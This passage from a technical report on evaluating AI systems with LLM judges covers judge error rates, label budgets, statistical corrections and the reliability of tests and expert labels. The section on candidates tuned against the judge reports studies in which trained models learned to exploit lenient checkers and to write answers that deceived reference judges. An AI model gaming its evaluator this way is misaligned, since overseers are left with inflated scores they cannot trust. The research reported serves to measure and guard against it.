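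Landesberg and Narayan recommend a transport test that uses a few labels from each new candidate, a compromise between fully reusing an earlier reliability measurement and starting again. For ranking candidates, they allow the judge to be biased as long as the bias doesn't change the order, but for reporting a candidate's actual quality, they require the average bias to be zero. This difference matters little in practice when candidates are close, because even a small bias that affects only one of them can change the order.

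### When the judge changes

Judges change too, because teams switch to better models and vendors replace old versions. Yang and colleagues studied two kinds of upgrade. For upgrades to larger models, they compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For upgrades to newer versions, they compared four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. All eight judges worked on the same four datasets.

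| Dataset | Items | Smallest Qwen3 | Largest Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar (pairs designed to mislead judges) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM (general instructions) | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical questions, three grades) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The largest Qwen3 judge was much more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM, and it seemed worse on the technical questions. Of the 18 upgrade steps the researchers tested, only the one from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought statistically clear gains, which were on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. None of the MiniMax releases was clearly better or worse than the one before.

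Bias also varied between judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge changed 32% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax judges. Empty padding swayed it about 55% of the time, compared with about 13% for the MiniMax judges. Switching judges can therefore change the scores of long-winded candidates even if the candidates stay the same.

Two judge versions can be equally accurate and still rank candidates differently. If each is right on 80% of items, they can disagree on up to 40%, and the new version's mistakes may favour a different candidate. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy over whole datasets, not for each candidate, so their MiniMax results don't show that a team could upgrade without affecting its rankings. The change can also be drastic, as MagicSchool found after a vendor's upgrade.

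For this reason a team has to rescore old answers before it compares old and new scores. Suppose the old refund judge gave assistant A 70%, and the shop then upgrades to a version that passes 95% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. The new version would give A

0.95 × 66.7% + 0.40 × 33.3% = 76.7%

A challenger exactly as good as A would also get 76.7%. If the shop compared that with A's old score, it would see an improvement of nearly seven points that came entirely from the judge.

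Changing the judge takes much less work than changing the candidate, because an expert's label describes the answer and remains valid whichever judge is used. As Fiedler notes, a team can run the new judge on its existing labelled answers and measure the new error rates without more expert work. It can also run the new judge on A's other answers to get a comparable score. For this, the team needs to have kept the answers as well as the scores.

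If a team adjusts a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with a set of labels, agreement on those labels no longer shows how good the judge is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that was tuned on ten cases and came to fit those cases instead of human judgment in general. Teams should therefore keep some labelled answers out of tuning.

### When candidates are tuned against the judge

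The candidates considered so far did not depend on the judge. But a team often uses the judge's scores to choose between prompts or to train a model, which favours candidates that the judge overrates.

It can happen without any training. Suppose the shop writes 20 versions of B's prompt, and each gets two thirds of its answers correct. The judge passes 30% of bad answers on average, but this share varies between versions with a standard deviation of five points. Even with unlimited test questions, the judge will typically pass about 39% of the bad answers from the highest-scoring version. That version will score about three points above the average, which the shared correction turns into an apparent gain of five. The correction uses the measured specificity of 0.70, which is right for the average version, but the judge's specificity on the winner is only about 0.61.

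Training can push this further, because a model can discover new kinds of answers that the judge overrates. The size of this effect is usually hard to measure, since nobody knows the true quality of every answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a task where a program can calculate the true quality. A small model had to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request, and the program could determine exactly which factors had mattered. The researchers trained the model against several kinds of flawed checkers while the program also scored every answer.

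Training against the exact program raised true quality from 0.73 to 0.87 on policies the model had not seen. Training against a checker that was too lenient lowered it to 0.67, though the checker scored it at 0.94. The model had learned to exploit something the checker could not detect. The lenient checker did some harm in all ten further runs with other models and settings. The size of the harm varied, and it was statistically clear in seven of the runs.

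An LLM judge in the same experiment, though flawed, trained the model about as well as the exact program did. The researchers could predict the type of outcome before training from how often a checker preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it scored too high or too low on average. The lenient checker preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time. Among checkers that made this mistake equally often, those that scored too high did more damage than those that scored too low. This suggests that a team planning to tune candidates against a judge should care more about the judge's specificity than its sensitivity. However, the task was unusually precise, and results on open-ended answers could differ.

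Evidence from open-ended tasks is less exact because another language model's judgments have to serve as the ground truth. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small chat models against judges that had learned from a stronger reference judge. When the training judges did not reason before scoring, the chat models' scores from them kept rising while their scores from the reference judge fell. When the training judges did reason first, both scores rose, but the chat models had learned to write answers that deceived the reference judge too. Those answers also scored well on a public benchmark that used a different judge. A second judge is therefore a useful check, but it can have the same weakness as the first.

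Accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how reliable a judge will be on new candidates. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of creative writing. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but in seven of eight settings, training with them produced writing models that a reference judge rated lower. A different judge compared some of the results and found no clear difference, so the reversal may partly reflect the reference judge's preferences.

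Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, are more optimistic. They trained models on medical, legal and financial questions with up to 12 judges and scored the results with three leading models. Two cheap choices of judge came within one to three points of the best one on average, but the researchers identified these choices after seeing the results. Training with the weakest judge left the smallest model well below where it started. A model that acted as its own judge also got worse, even though its judgments agreed moderately with those of the three leading models.

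These findings are compatible, because a judge can be good enough to train a model and still give the result an inflated score. A promotion depends on that score. Two studies of prompt tuning, which is closer to what the refund shop would do, suggest how to check the score. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), prompts tuned with a single judge gained 2.8 to 6.7 points on that judge's scores. Prompts tuned with a group of judges gained only 1.0 point when one judge scored them alone and lost 0.8 when another did, so much of a gain can depend on which judge scores it.

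But the gain is sometimes real. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) rescored a tuned research agent with a judge from another company. The improvement was 0.129 with that judge and 0.069 with the original judges, though on only 12 tasks. If the shop tunes B's prompt with its judge, it should have experts label answers from the winning version, because labels from earlier versions can't show how far the tuning has exploited the judge's mistakes.

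## How many labels does the check need, and does the judge still save work?

Teams use an LLM judge to avoid paying experts for labels, but they still need some expert labels to measure how good the judge is. If that takes 500 labels, and 500 would have been enough to compare the candidates directly, the judge hasn't saved any labeling work. Critics of LLM judges argue that teams testing strong new models are usually close to this position. Defenders reply that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a good judge can greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

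### The factor-two limit

Dorner and colleagues measure the saving with a sample efficiency factor. A factor of 1.5 means that 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate of a candidate's score as 150 labels alone. They prove that, for pass/fail verdicts on randomly sampled answers, no unbiased method can have a factor above

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and ground truth on that candidate's answers. Collecting more verdicts can't raise this cap. PPI++, the weighted correction from the second view, reaches it when verdicts are unlimited.

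For a candidate with true rate x and pass rate p, the squared correlation is

ρ² = J² × x(1 − x) / [p(1 − p)]

For refund assistant A, this is 0.36 × 0.222 / 0.21 = 0.38, and the factor is 1.6. The shop's 200 labels can therefore be worth at most about 320.

The main result concerns candidates that are at least as good at their task as the judge is at judging. If the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the candidate's score, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of each label.

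To see why, suppose a new assistant gets 90% of its answers right and the judge agrees with the experts on 90% of them. Among 1,000 answers, 100 are bad and the judge makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, all its mistakes are rejections of good answers, so it passes 800 good answers and rejects 100 good and 100 bad ones. Only expert labels can show how many of the rejected answers are good. Without the judge, the variance of a label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Once the verdict is known, the variance is zero for the 80% of answers that pass and 0.25 for the 20% that fail, or 0.05 on average. In this best case, each label used with the judge's verdicts is therefore worth 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 labels used alone.

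| How the judge makes its 100 mistakes | ρ² | What 100 labels are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects all 100 bad answers and 100 good ones | 0.44 | 180 |
| Rejects 50 bad answers and 50 good ones | 0.20 | 125 |
| Passes every answer | No information | 100 |

The agreement rate is 90% in every row, so a team can't tell from it how much work the judge will save. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100% can save no work.

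They also calculated the cap from real verdicts. When GPT-4 judged six chatbots on MT-Bench, the cap came close to two for some of them but never reached it. On MMLU, three models judged other models' answers by comparing them with their own, and the cap was often well below two. It exceeded two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. These figures are upper limits on what any correction could have saved, so a real team would have saved somewhat less. The models are all old now, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the candidate, and both have improved since.

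### When judging is easier than the task

The limit rises when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the candidate. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many, the limit becomes 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could make each label worth up to four. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings in labels on tasks where checking is much easier than doing, on those with enough data to train a specialised judge, and for the weaker models that companies choose to save money.

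The saving still shrinks as candidates improve. The next table shows the cap for a judge with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95.

| Candidate's true score | What 100 labels are worth at most |
| --- | --- |
| 67% | 479 |
| 80% | 373 |
| 90% | 253 |
| 95% | 181 |
| 98% | 133 |

A judge that is more accurate than the candidate doesn't always save many labels. The refund judge is wrong on one sixth of A's answers, and A is wrong on a third of its questions. Those error rates would allow the judge to reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of four, but the actual factor is only 1.6.

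A judge can save more work if it gives a probability instead of a bare verdict. On MMLU, using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities raised the factor for every model. It rose slightly above two for Llama-3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for models whose accuracy was closer to the judge's or higher.

Lee and colleagues ask when a team should spend its labels on measuring the judge's error rates and when it should simply grade the candidate. They assume the Rogan-Gladen correction and an unlimited number of judged answers. With many labels, the corrected judge is more precise than the labels alone if

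x(1 − x) ≥ [(1 − x) × specificity × (1 − specificity) + x × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)] / J²

If sensitivity and specificity are equal, this gives the following ranges.

| Sensitivity and specificity | True scores for which the corrected judge is better |
| --- | --- |
| 0.85 each | None |
| 0.90 each | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 each | 6% to 94% |
| 0.99 each | 1% to 99% |

The refund judge doesn't meet the condition at any true score. For assistant A, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.36, so 200 labels used with this correction are worth only about 123 direct labels. With PPI++, the same 200 labels are worth up to 320 direct labels, so whether this judge saves work or adds to it depends on the method.

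Lee and colleagues placed seven judges on this map, using Chatbot Arena comparisons of an old model, Alpaca-13B, with other models. None of the seven qualified, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, even the small GPT-4.1-mini qualified. Newer judges may well qualify on Chatbot Arena, but the result depends as much on the task as on the judge.

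Another way to measure a judge's usefulness is by how many people it could replace. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) measured this on a grammar benchmark made up of sentence pairs, some of which were faulty pairs. LLM judges agreed with the majority of a separate group of people on 94% to 95% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, compared with 47% for a single person. Counting both missed faults and false alarms, no LLM judge could replace more than one person.

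### How many labels to budget

Lee and colleagues estimate that it takes about 200 labels to get an interval less than ten points wide. Their example uses the refund judge's error rates, a pass rate of 30% and unlimited judged answers. This case is unusually easy because the judge passes 30% of bad answers, so a pass rate of 30% implies that none of the answers is good, and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. Even so, their formula gives a width of 13 points for 100 good and 100 bad answers. The width drops below ten only with nearly 200 of each, so the estimate may mean about 200 labels of each kind.

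For assistant A, an interval of ±5 points requires these numbers of labels, again with unlimited judged answers:

| Method | Labels |
| --- | --- |
| PPI++ | 212 |
| Labels alone | 342 |
| Rogan-Gladen, half good and half bad answers | 541 |

Other checks need different numbers of labels. Omar and colleagues report that around 100 items are often enough to test whether a judge can replace an annotator. Because their test measures agreement between people, each item needs labels from at least two people, for a total of at least 200 labels. Bounding a judge's error rate on agent runs requires enough separate tasks, and Gan and colleagues could not certify any judge on a collection with only 13 test tasks.

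*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises teams to drop a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2. Such a judge adds at most 25% to the value of the labels. The paper also requires separate labels for tuning the judge's prompt, which a team should include when planning how many labels to collect.

### Which answers to label

A team can often learn more from the same number of labels by choosing carefully which answers to label. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a judge to decide whether citations were real or invented. The judge agreed with hand labels 96% of the time, above the required 90%, but a judge that called every citation real might have done as well. The study then labelled 150 citations from four groups, chosen so that invented ones were common, and weighted the results to correct for this. The sample contained 73 invented citations,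 and the judge caught 78% of them, with an interval from 67% to 86%. If one citation in 20 were invented, a random sample would need about 1,460 labels to include as many. One person supplied all the labels, and a larger sample would not fix that weakness.

When a team is choosing between two judges, the answers they disagree on are the most useful to label. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) had DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 judge the same 3,000 answers about finance. An author labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements, then weighted the two groups by their share of the 3,000. DeepSeek was right 91.4% of the time and Claude 90.0%. The margin of error on this 1.4-point gap is about one point, because every disagreement was labelled. A random sample of 504 answers would have had a margin of about 2.5 points, too wide to tell which judge was more accurate.

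With few labels, a team is more likely to choose the worse judge. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at IBM, where few experts can assess work on old programming languages such as COBOL. If two judges have true accuracies of 90% and 85%, and a team checks each on its own set of 25 answers, the worse judge will score higher 22% of the time and the two will tie 15% of the time. If both judges grade the same 25 answers, and exactly one of them is right on only 10% of such answers, the worse judge will score higher about 12% of the time, with no extra labels needed.

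The same problem arises if different experts label different answers. If one expert labels A's refund answers and a more lenient colleague labels B's, the colleague's leniency will make B seem better. Each expert should therefore label answers from both assistants. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* adds that, in a paired comparison, every question chosen for labelling needs a label for each candidate.

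A team can also use the judge's own scores to decide where labels are needed. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, propose dividing search results into groups before sampling. In principle, groups with more varied human verdicts should get more labels. But the team has to guess the variation before it has labels, and an overconfident judge will make that guess too low. If the judge gives answers a 98% chance of being good, the implied variance is only 0.02, compared with 0.25 at 50%. In one case from *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), scores near 1 cut a group's quota from 25 labels to five, although people's verdicts on that group varied.

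If a team doesn't know how many labels it will need, it can collect them gradually. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents confidence intervals that stay valid even if the team checks them after every label and stops when they are narrow enough. In its simulations, people audited 5% to 15% of the answers. The intervals stayed valid when the judges were biased, when their errors were highly correlated, and when they all failed on the same 8% of answers. A bad judge only raised the number of labels needed, because the random audits guaranteed validity.

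### Ranking candidates without labels

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) show in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that a team can rank candidates correctly from pass/fail verdicts, without any labels, if the judge has the same error rates for every candidate and a J above zero. The team still won't know the candidates' true scores.

They also allow for a judge that treats its own answers differently but all other candidates alike. A team then needs at least two such judges and four candidates. The judges can be compared on the candidates they both grade fairly, which determines the positions of the other candidates.

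When a judge uses three or more grades for answers, such as bad (1 point), fair (2) and good (3), even unlimited data may not determine the order.

| | Bad | Fair | Good | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant X, judge's grades | 30% | 36% | 34% | 2.04 |
| Assistant Y, judge's grades | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 |
| X, if the judge calls a quarter of fair answers bad | 18% | 48% | 34% | 2.16 |
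| Y, if the judge calls a quarter of fair answers bad | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.20 |

Assistant X is better if the judge is always right, but assistant Y is better if the judge is slightly harsh. Both explanations fit the grades equally well, and in both the judge treats the assistants alike. Telling which explanation is correct requires labels or prior knowledge of how the judge tends to grade.

Vossler and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian model, in which the team states how far it thinks the judge's error rates may vary and then checks whether the ranking holds under other assumptions. On several benchmarks, this produced more accurate rankings and intervals that better reflected the uncertainty. It is a sensible way to test a ranking, but the team still needs a basis for its assumptions. In Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen, two judges treated the models very differently, which is a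 reason not to assume equal error rates without labels.

### Screening judges without labels

A team can also run checks without labels to discard broken judges before experts start work. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tried this on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Five judges scored two small models, each trained on three amounts of data, on seven criteria across 200 practice scenarios. The researchers looked for missing or constant scores, compared three locally run judges with two commercial ones, tested for favouritism towards related models, and checked whether the choice of coach depended on the judge.

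The screening found that many of one model's answers had been cut off, which partly explained why the other model led in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and criterion. It also found that one commercial judge flagged invented facts that no other judge found. The researchers detected no favouritism by their criterion for it, and none of the seven scoring criteria showed a clear difference between the two coaches.

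However, the study could not establish whether any judge was right. Claude had written both the training data and the reference answers, and no dental expert had checked them or the coaches' answers. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that judges can agree because they share a bias. Their rule for keeping a judge is also lenient. A local judge passes a criterion if the data show no clear difference between its agreement with the commercial judges and their agreement with each other. A judge passes more easily on a smaller test because the intervals are wider.

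One set of labelled answers can test any number of judges, so screening out judges saves fewer labels than it might seem. Finding faulty candidates and cut-off answers before experts spend time on them saves more.

### When the judge pays for itself

The break-even point depends on the prices of labels and verdicts. Labelling for Jain and colleagues took 200 hours (also reported in AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*), or 6.6 minutes per program and model. At $60 an hour, a label costs about $6.50. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 judges scored 977 essays three times each for about $460, or 1.3 cents per score. Verdicts are so much cheaper than labels that a judge's main extra cost is the labels used to tune it.

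If those verdicts are plentiful, PPI++ saves a share ρ² of the labels that direct grading would need. The judge therefore saves work if

labels needed without the judge > labels used for tuning / ρ²

With 100 tuning labels and assistant A's ρ² of 0.38, the break-even point is about 260 labels. For a smaller evaluation, the shop should have experts grade the answers directly. With a ρ² of 0.2, the break-even point rises to 500.

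Suppose the shop wants to measure the gap between two assistants to within five points. Direct grading takes about 640 labels per assistant. PPI++ takes about 420, along with 5,000 judged answers per assistant. If the work can be tested automatically, the shop could instead write 640 tests and reuse them for every assistant. The table assumes 5 cents to generate and judge an answer, 100 labels for tuning, half an hour to write a test and 50 cents to run it. It also assumes later assistants are about as good as A and B.

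| Method | 2 assistants | 7 assistants | 20 assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts grade every assistant | $8,300 | $29,200 | $83,500 |
| Judge, with new labels for every assistant | $6,700 | $21,700 | $60,800 |
| Automated tests | $19,900 | $21,500 | $25,700 |

The judge saves about 20% of the work when the shop compares two assistants and 27% when it compares 20. Tests take the most work at first but the least from the seventh assistant on, because a test works on any assistant while a label describes only one answer. If a test took ten minutes to write, tests would take the least work from the third assistant on.

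If the shop labelled only A's answers and applied the same correction to every challenger, each new challenger would cost about $250 instead of $3,000. But without labels for the challenger's answers, the shop couldn't tell whether the judge favours that challenger.

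## How good is the ground truth itself?

All four views compare a judge or a candidate with a reference the team trusts, such as a test, an expert's label or user behaviour. Each can be wrong. Tests can pass a broken program, experts can give the same answer very different grades, and customers can be happy with an assistant that breaks the shop's rules.

Some people prefer tests to expert labels, arguing that a test makes the same mistakes every time, so a team can find and fix them. Those who prefer expert labels reply that a test checks only what its designers thought of. The dispute matters when comparing candidates because errors in the ground truth, like a judge's errors, can favour one candidate over another.

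### The chance that a passing output is correct

Suppose a set of tests passes every correct output and 10% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, a model that is right 30% of the time produces 300 correct outputs and 700 wrong ones. All 300 correct outputs pass, and so do 70 wrong ones, so a passing output is correct 300/370 = 81% of the time. If x is the share of the model's outputs that are correct and f is the share of wrong outputs that pass,

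chance that a passing output is correct = x / [x + f × (1 − x)]

| Model's share of correct outputs | Outputs that pass, of 1,000 | Wrong outputs among them | Chance that a passing output is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 190 | 90 | 53% |
| 30% | 370 | 70 | 81% |
| 50% | 550 | 50 | 91% |
| 80% | 820 | 20 | 98% |

The tests are equally strict in every row, but a passing patch is more likely to be correct when it comes from a better model. This is a problem for the rule of shipping the cheapest passing patch. A passing patch from the 30% model is wrong 19% of the time, compared with 2% for the 80% model. A patch from the weaker model that saves $1 is the better choice only if a bad patch costs the team less than about $6.

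Trying again until something passes does not remove the problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that makes N attempts and submits a random one of those that pass:

chance of submitting a correct output = chance that a passing output is correct × [1 − (1 − pass rate)^N]

For the 30% model, this gives 30% with one attempt, 73% with five and 80% with ten, and it never exceeds 81%. A model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt is therefore more accurate than the weaker model with any number of tested attempts. Real models gain even less from retrying, because some tasks are much harder than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved maths problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them, but the actual figure was 61%.

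It is a simplification to assume that the tests pass 10% of every model's wrong answers. On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that tests pass a larger share of the wrong answers from stronger models, probably because those answers are closer to being right. This narrows the gap in reliability between the two models' passes but is unlikely to close it. The tests would have to pass 93% of the 80% model's wrong answers to make its passes as unreliable as the 30% model's.

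*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the gap directly on two sets of short Python exercises. Each exercise had a few original tests and a much more thorough hidden set. The researchers had models write at least 50 solutions to each exercise, kept those that passed the original tests and then ran the hidden tests on them. Among these, solutions from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For some models, a solution that passed the original tests was still less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o.

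They also simulated a team that gains one point for a correct solution and loses four for a wrong one that passes. Even when computing was free, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the simulation. Models solve the easy exercises within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard exercises, where a passing solution is more often wrong.

The models are now old. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor original tests, so a team can reduce it by writing better tests. But a team that uses the same tests to filter solutions and to compare models would not see the problem, because every solution it kept would count as correct.

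### Patches that pass the tests but need more work

A patch can also pass its tests and still be unusable. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, and none was ready to merge.

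Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one had a fault in its main functionality. METR estimated that fixing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time people had needed for the tasks. These are rough estimates from a tiny sample, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

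METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is much stronger evidence. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches that AI had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they did not know who or what had written each patch.

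The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their judgment is also a noisy reference. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After the adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24 points below the test scores on average, and the maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style, but others because the patches broke other code or did not solve the problem.

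Tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid patch. When maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, they found this mistake in only one. A team with little time for expert review should therefore spend most of it on outputs that pass.

The gap can affect which model a team chooses. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality. Test scores clearly improved, but the share of patches that maintainers would accept hardly changed. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models.

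METR's study shows that the pass rate overstated how much of the work was finished. The gap may be different for current models, since the newest one tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents also had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, as a human developer would. METR still considers tests useful for comparing models.

### Four ways to score the same customer-service conversations

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared tests, judges and people on tasks similar to the refund shop's. The tasks came from the airline and retail parts of tau2-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*. Two older OpenAI models attempted 90 tasks three times each under four conditions, which gave 2,160 episodes. Im scored every episode in four ways:

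- Native scoring, the benchmark's own check, compares the final database and the agent's actions with the correct result.
- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the conversation and the agent's actions.
- The same judge also receives the company's policy.
- A simple rule, which needs no model, checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

The judge without the policy gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the episodes but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed. Measured against native scoring, the judge's sensitivity was 0.99 and its specificity was 0.08, so its J was about 0.06.

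This comparison alone does not show whether the judge or native scoring was wrong, so Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the benchmark's correct result. They decided whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the data or leave it alone. They settled disagreements by discussion. The table shows how often each method matched the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

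| Method | Task handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about changing data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native scoring | 82% | 65% | 76% |
| Judge | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| Judge with policy | 62% | 67% | 60% |
| Simple rule | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 57% | 69% | 56% |

Native scoring matched the final labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly about as often as the two annotators had initially agreed with each other (84%). The judge did hardly better than answering "yes" every time. In most of its mistakes, it passed work that people would have failed.

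The most serious failures were forbidden changes, such as cancelling a booking that the policy did not allow the customer to cancel. The judge passed all 11 of these in the labelled sample when it was given a shortened conversation, and 10 when it was given the full one. When it was also given the policy, it passed all 11 with either version. The simple rule and native scoring each caught all 11.

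The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but the definition of a forbidden change guaranteed that it would. Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for no change and the annotators agreed that the agent should not have made one, and the rule flags every change in such a task. A fairer test is the 53 episodes in which the annotators found any wrong decision about changing data, including changes with the wrong content.

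| Method | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Wrong decisions caught, of 53 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini, full conversation | 10 | 6 to 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The rule missed more than half of the wrong decisions, mostly because it can't check whether a change had the right content. GPT-5.6 Sol caught more of them but also marked more correct episodes as failures. With the policy, it caught nearly all the wrong decisions, but it marked almost every episode as a failure, including 40 of the 55 fully correct ones. The rule is a useful addition to a judge because it takes almost no compute to run, but someone has to specify in advance which requests call for a change.

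Im also tested whether an automatic check before each change could prevent forbidden ones. Without the check, agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail episodes, as measured by the simple rule. The check brought no statistically significant improvement. In two retail episodes that Im traced, it blocked or discouraged valid requests because the program had cut the order's status or the customer's login from the text the checking model received. This is a reason to test any automatic check on cases that should pass as well as cases that should fail.

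None of the four methods measured policy compliance well. Each matched the human labels less often than a rule that always answered "yes". The labels were also least reliable for this criterion. The two annotators agreed on 65% of episodes at first, and on 74% after they met to settle the criteria and judged the episodes again. Native scoring can't replace the labels because it can miss policy violations. Im cites an earlier study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the agents' data changes broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

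A judge may do much better if it knows the correct outcome. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), a language model infers the final state of the data from the conversation, and judges compare that state with the expected one. Those judges agreed with people more than 90% of the time. With this method, much of the work is writing down the correct outcome for every task, as it is for an ordinary test.

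### Errors in expert labels

A few labelling mistakes can make a good judge look bad. Suppose experts label the shop's 180 good answers and 20 bad ones, and mislabel 5% of each group at random, so that nine good answers are labelled bad and one bad answer is labelled good. A perfect judge would pass the nine mislabelled good answers. It would therefore reject only 19 of the 28 answers labelled bad, and the shop would measure its specificity as 68% when the true figure is 100%.

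The shop can correct this by having a second expert review the ten answers on which the judge and the labels disagree. It should also recheck a random sample of the agreements. Otherwise it will miss cases where the first expert and the judge made the same mistake, and the judge will look better than it is.

### Answers with more than one defensible label

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. A reply to an angry customer may seem firm on one reading and rude on another, and a single expert may find both readings reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most labelling tasks hide it by forcing people to choose one label.

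A forced choice can lead a team to pick the wrong judge. Suppose the shop wants to hold back any reply a customer could reasonably find rude, and compares two judges' ratings with its experts' ratings on 100 replies.

| | Experts | Judge P | Judge Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 clearly polite replies | Polite | Polite | Polite |
| 10 clearly rude replies | Rude | Rude | Rude |
| 30 borderline replies, one label allowed | Polite | Polite | Rude |
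| 30 borderline replies, both labels allowed | Both | Polite only | Both |

With one label per reply, judge P agrees with the experts on every reply and judge Q on only 70, so the shop would choose P. But P does not flag the 30 borderline replies as possibly rude, and would let them all through. Q would hold back exactly the replies the shop wants to stop.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters are forced to pick one label, their answers can't reveal how often they found both labels reasonable unless the task includes a rule for such cases. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that, across 11 rating tasks and nine language models, the usual method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected when raters could choose multiple labels. In one example on toxic comments, the best judge ranked second to last when the researchers compared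 forced labels.

These figures depend on how often someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other. The researchers had to assume this share because the human data contained only forced labels, and they varied it over the range they had measured in language models. When it was below about 20%, the best method for comparing forced labels selected judges that were nearly as good.

The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell people exactly when to use it. If that isn't possible, people can mark every label they find reasonable. A team that already has forced labels can collect both forced and multiple labels for about 100 items and use them to estimate the multiple labels for the rest. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as having multiple labels for every item.

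### One exam answer with grades of 1, 7 and 8

Detailed grading rules and trained experts do not always prevent this kind of disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. Each grader received the question, the official grading rules, a reference answer and the candidate's answer.

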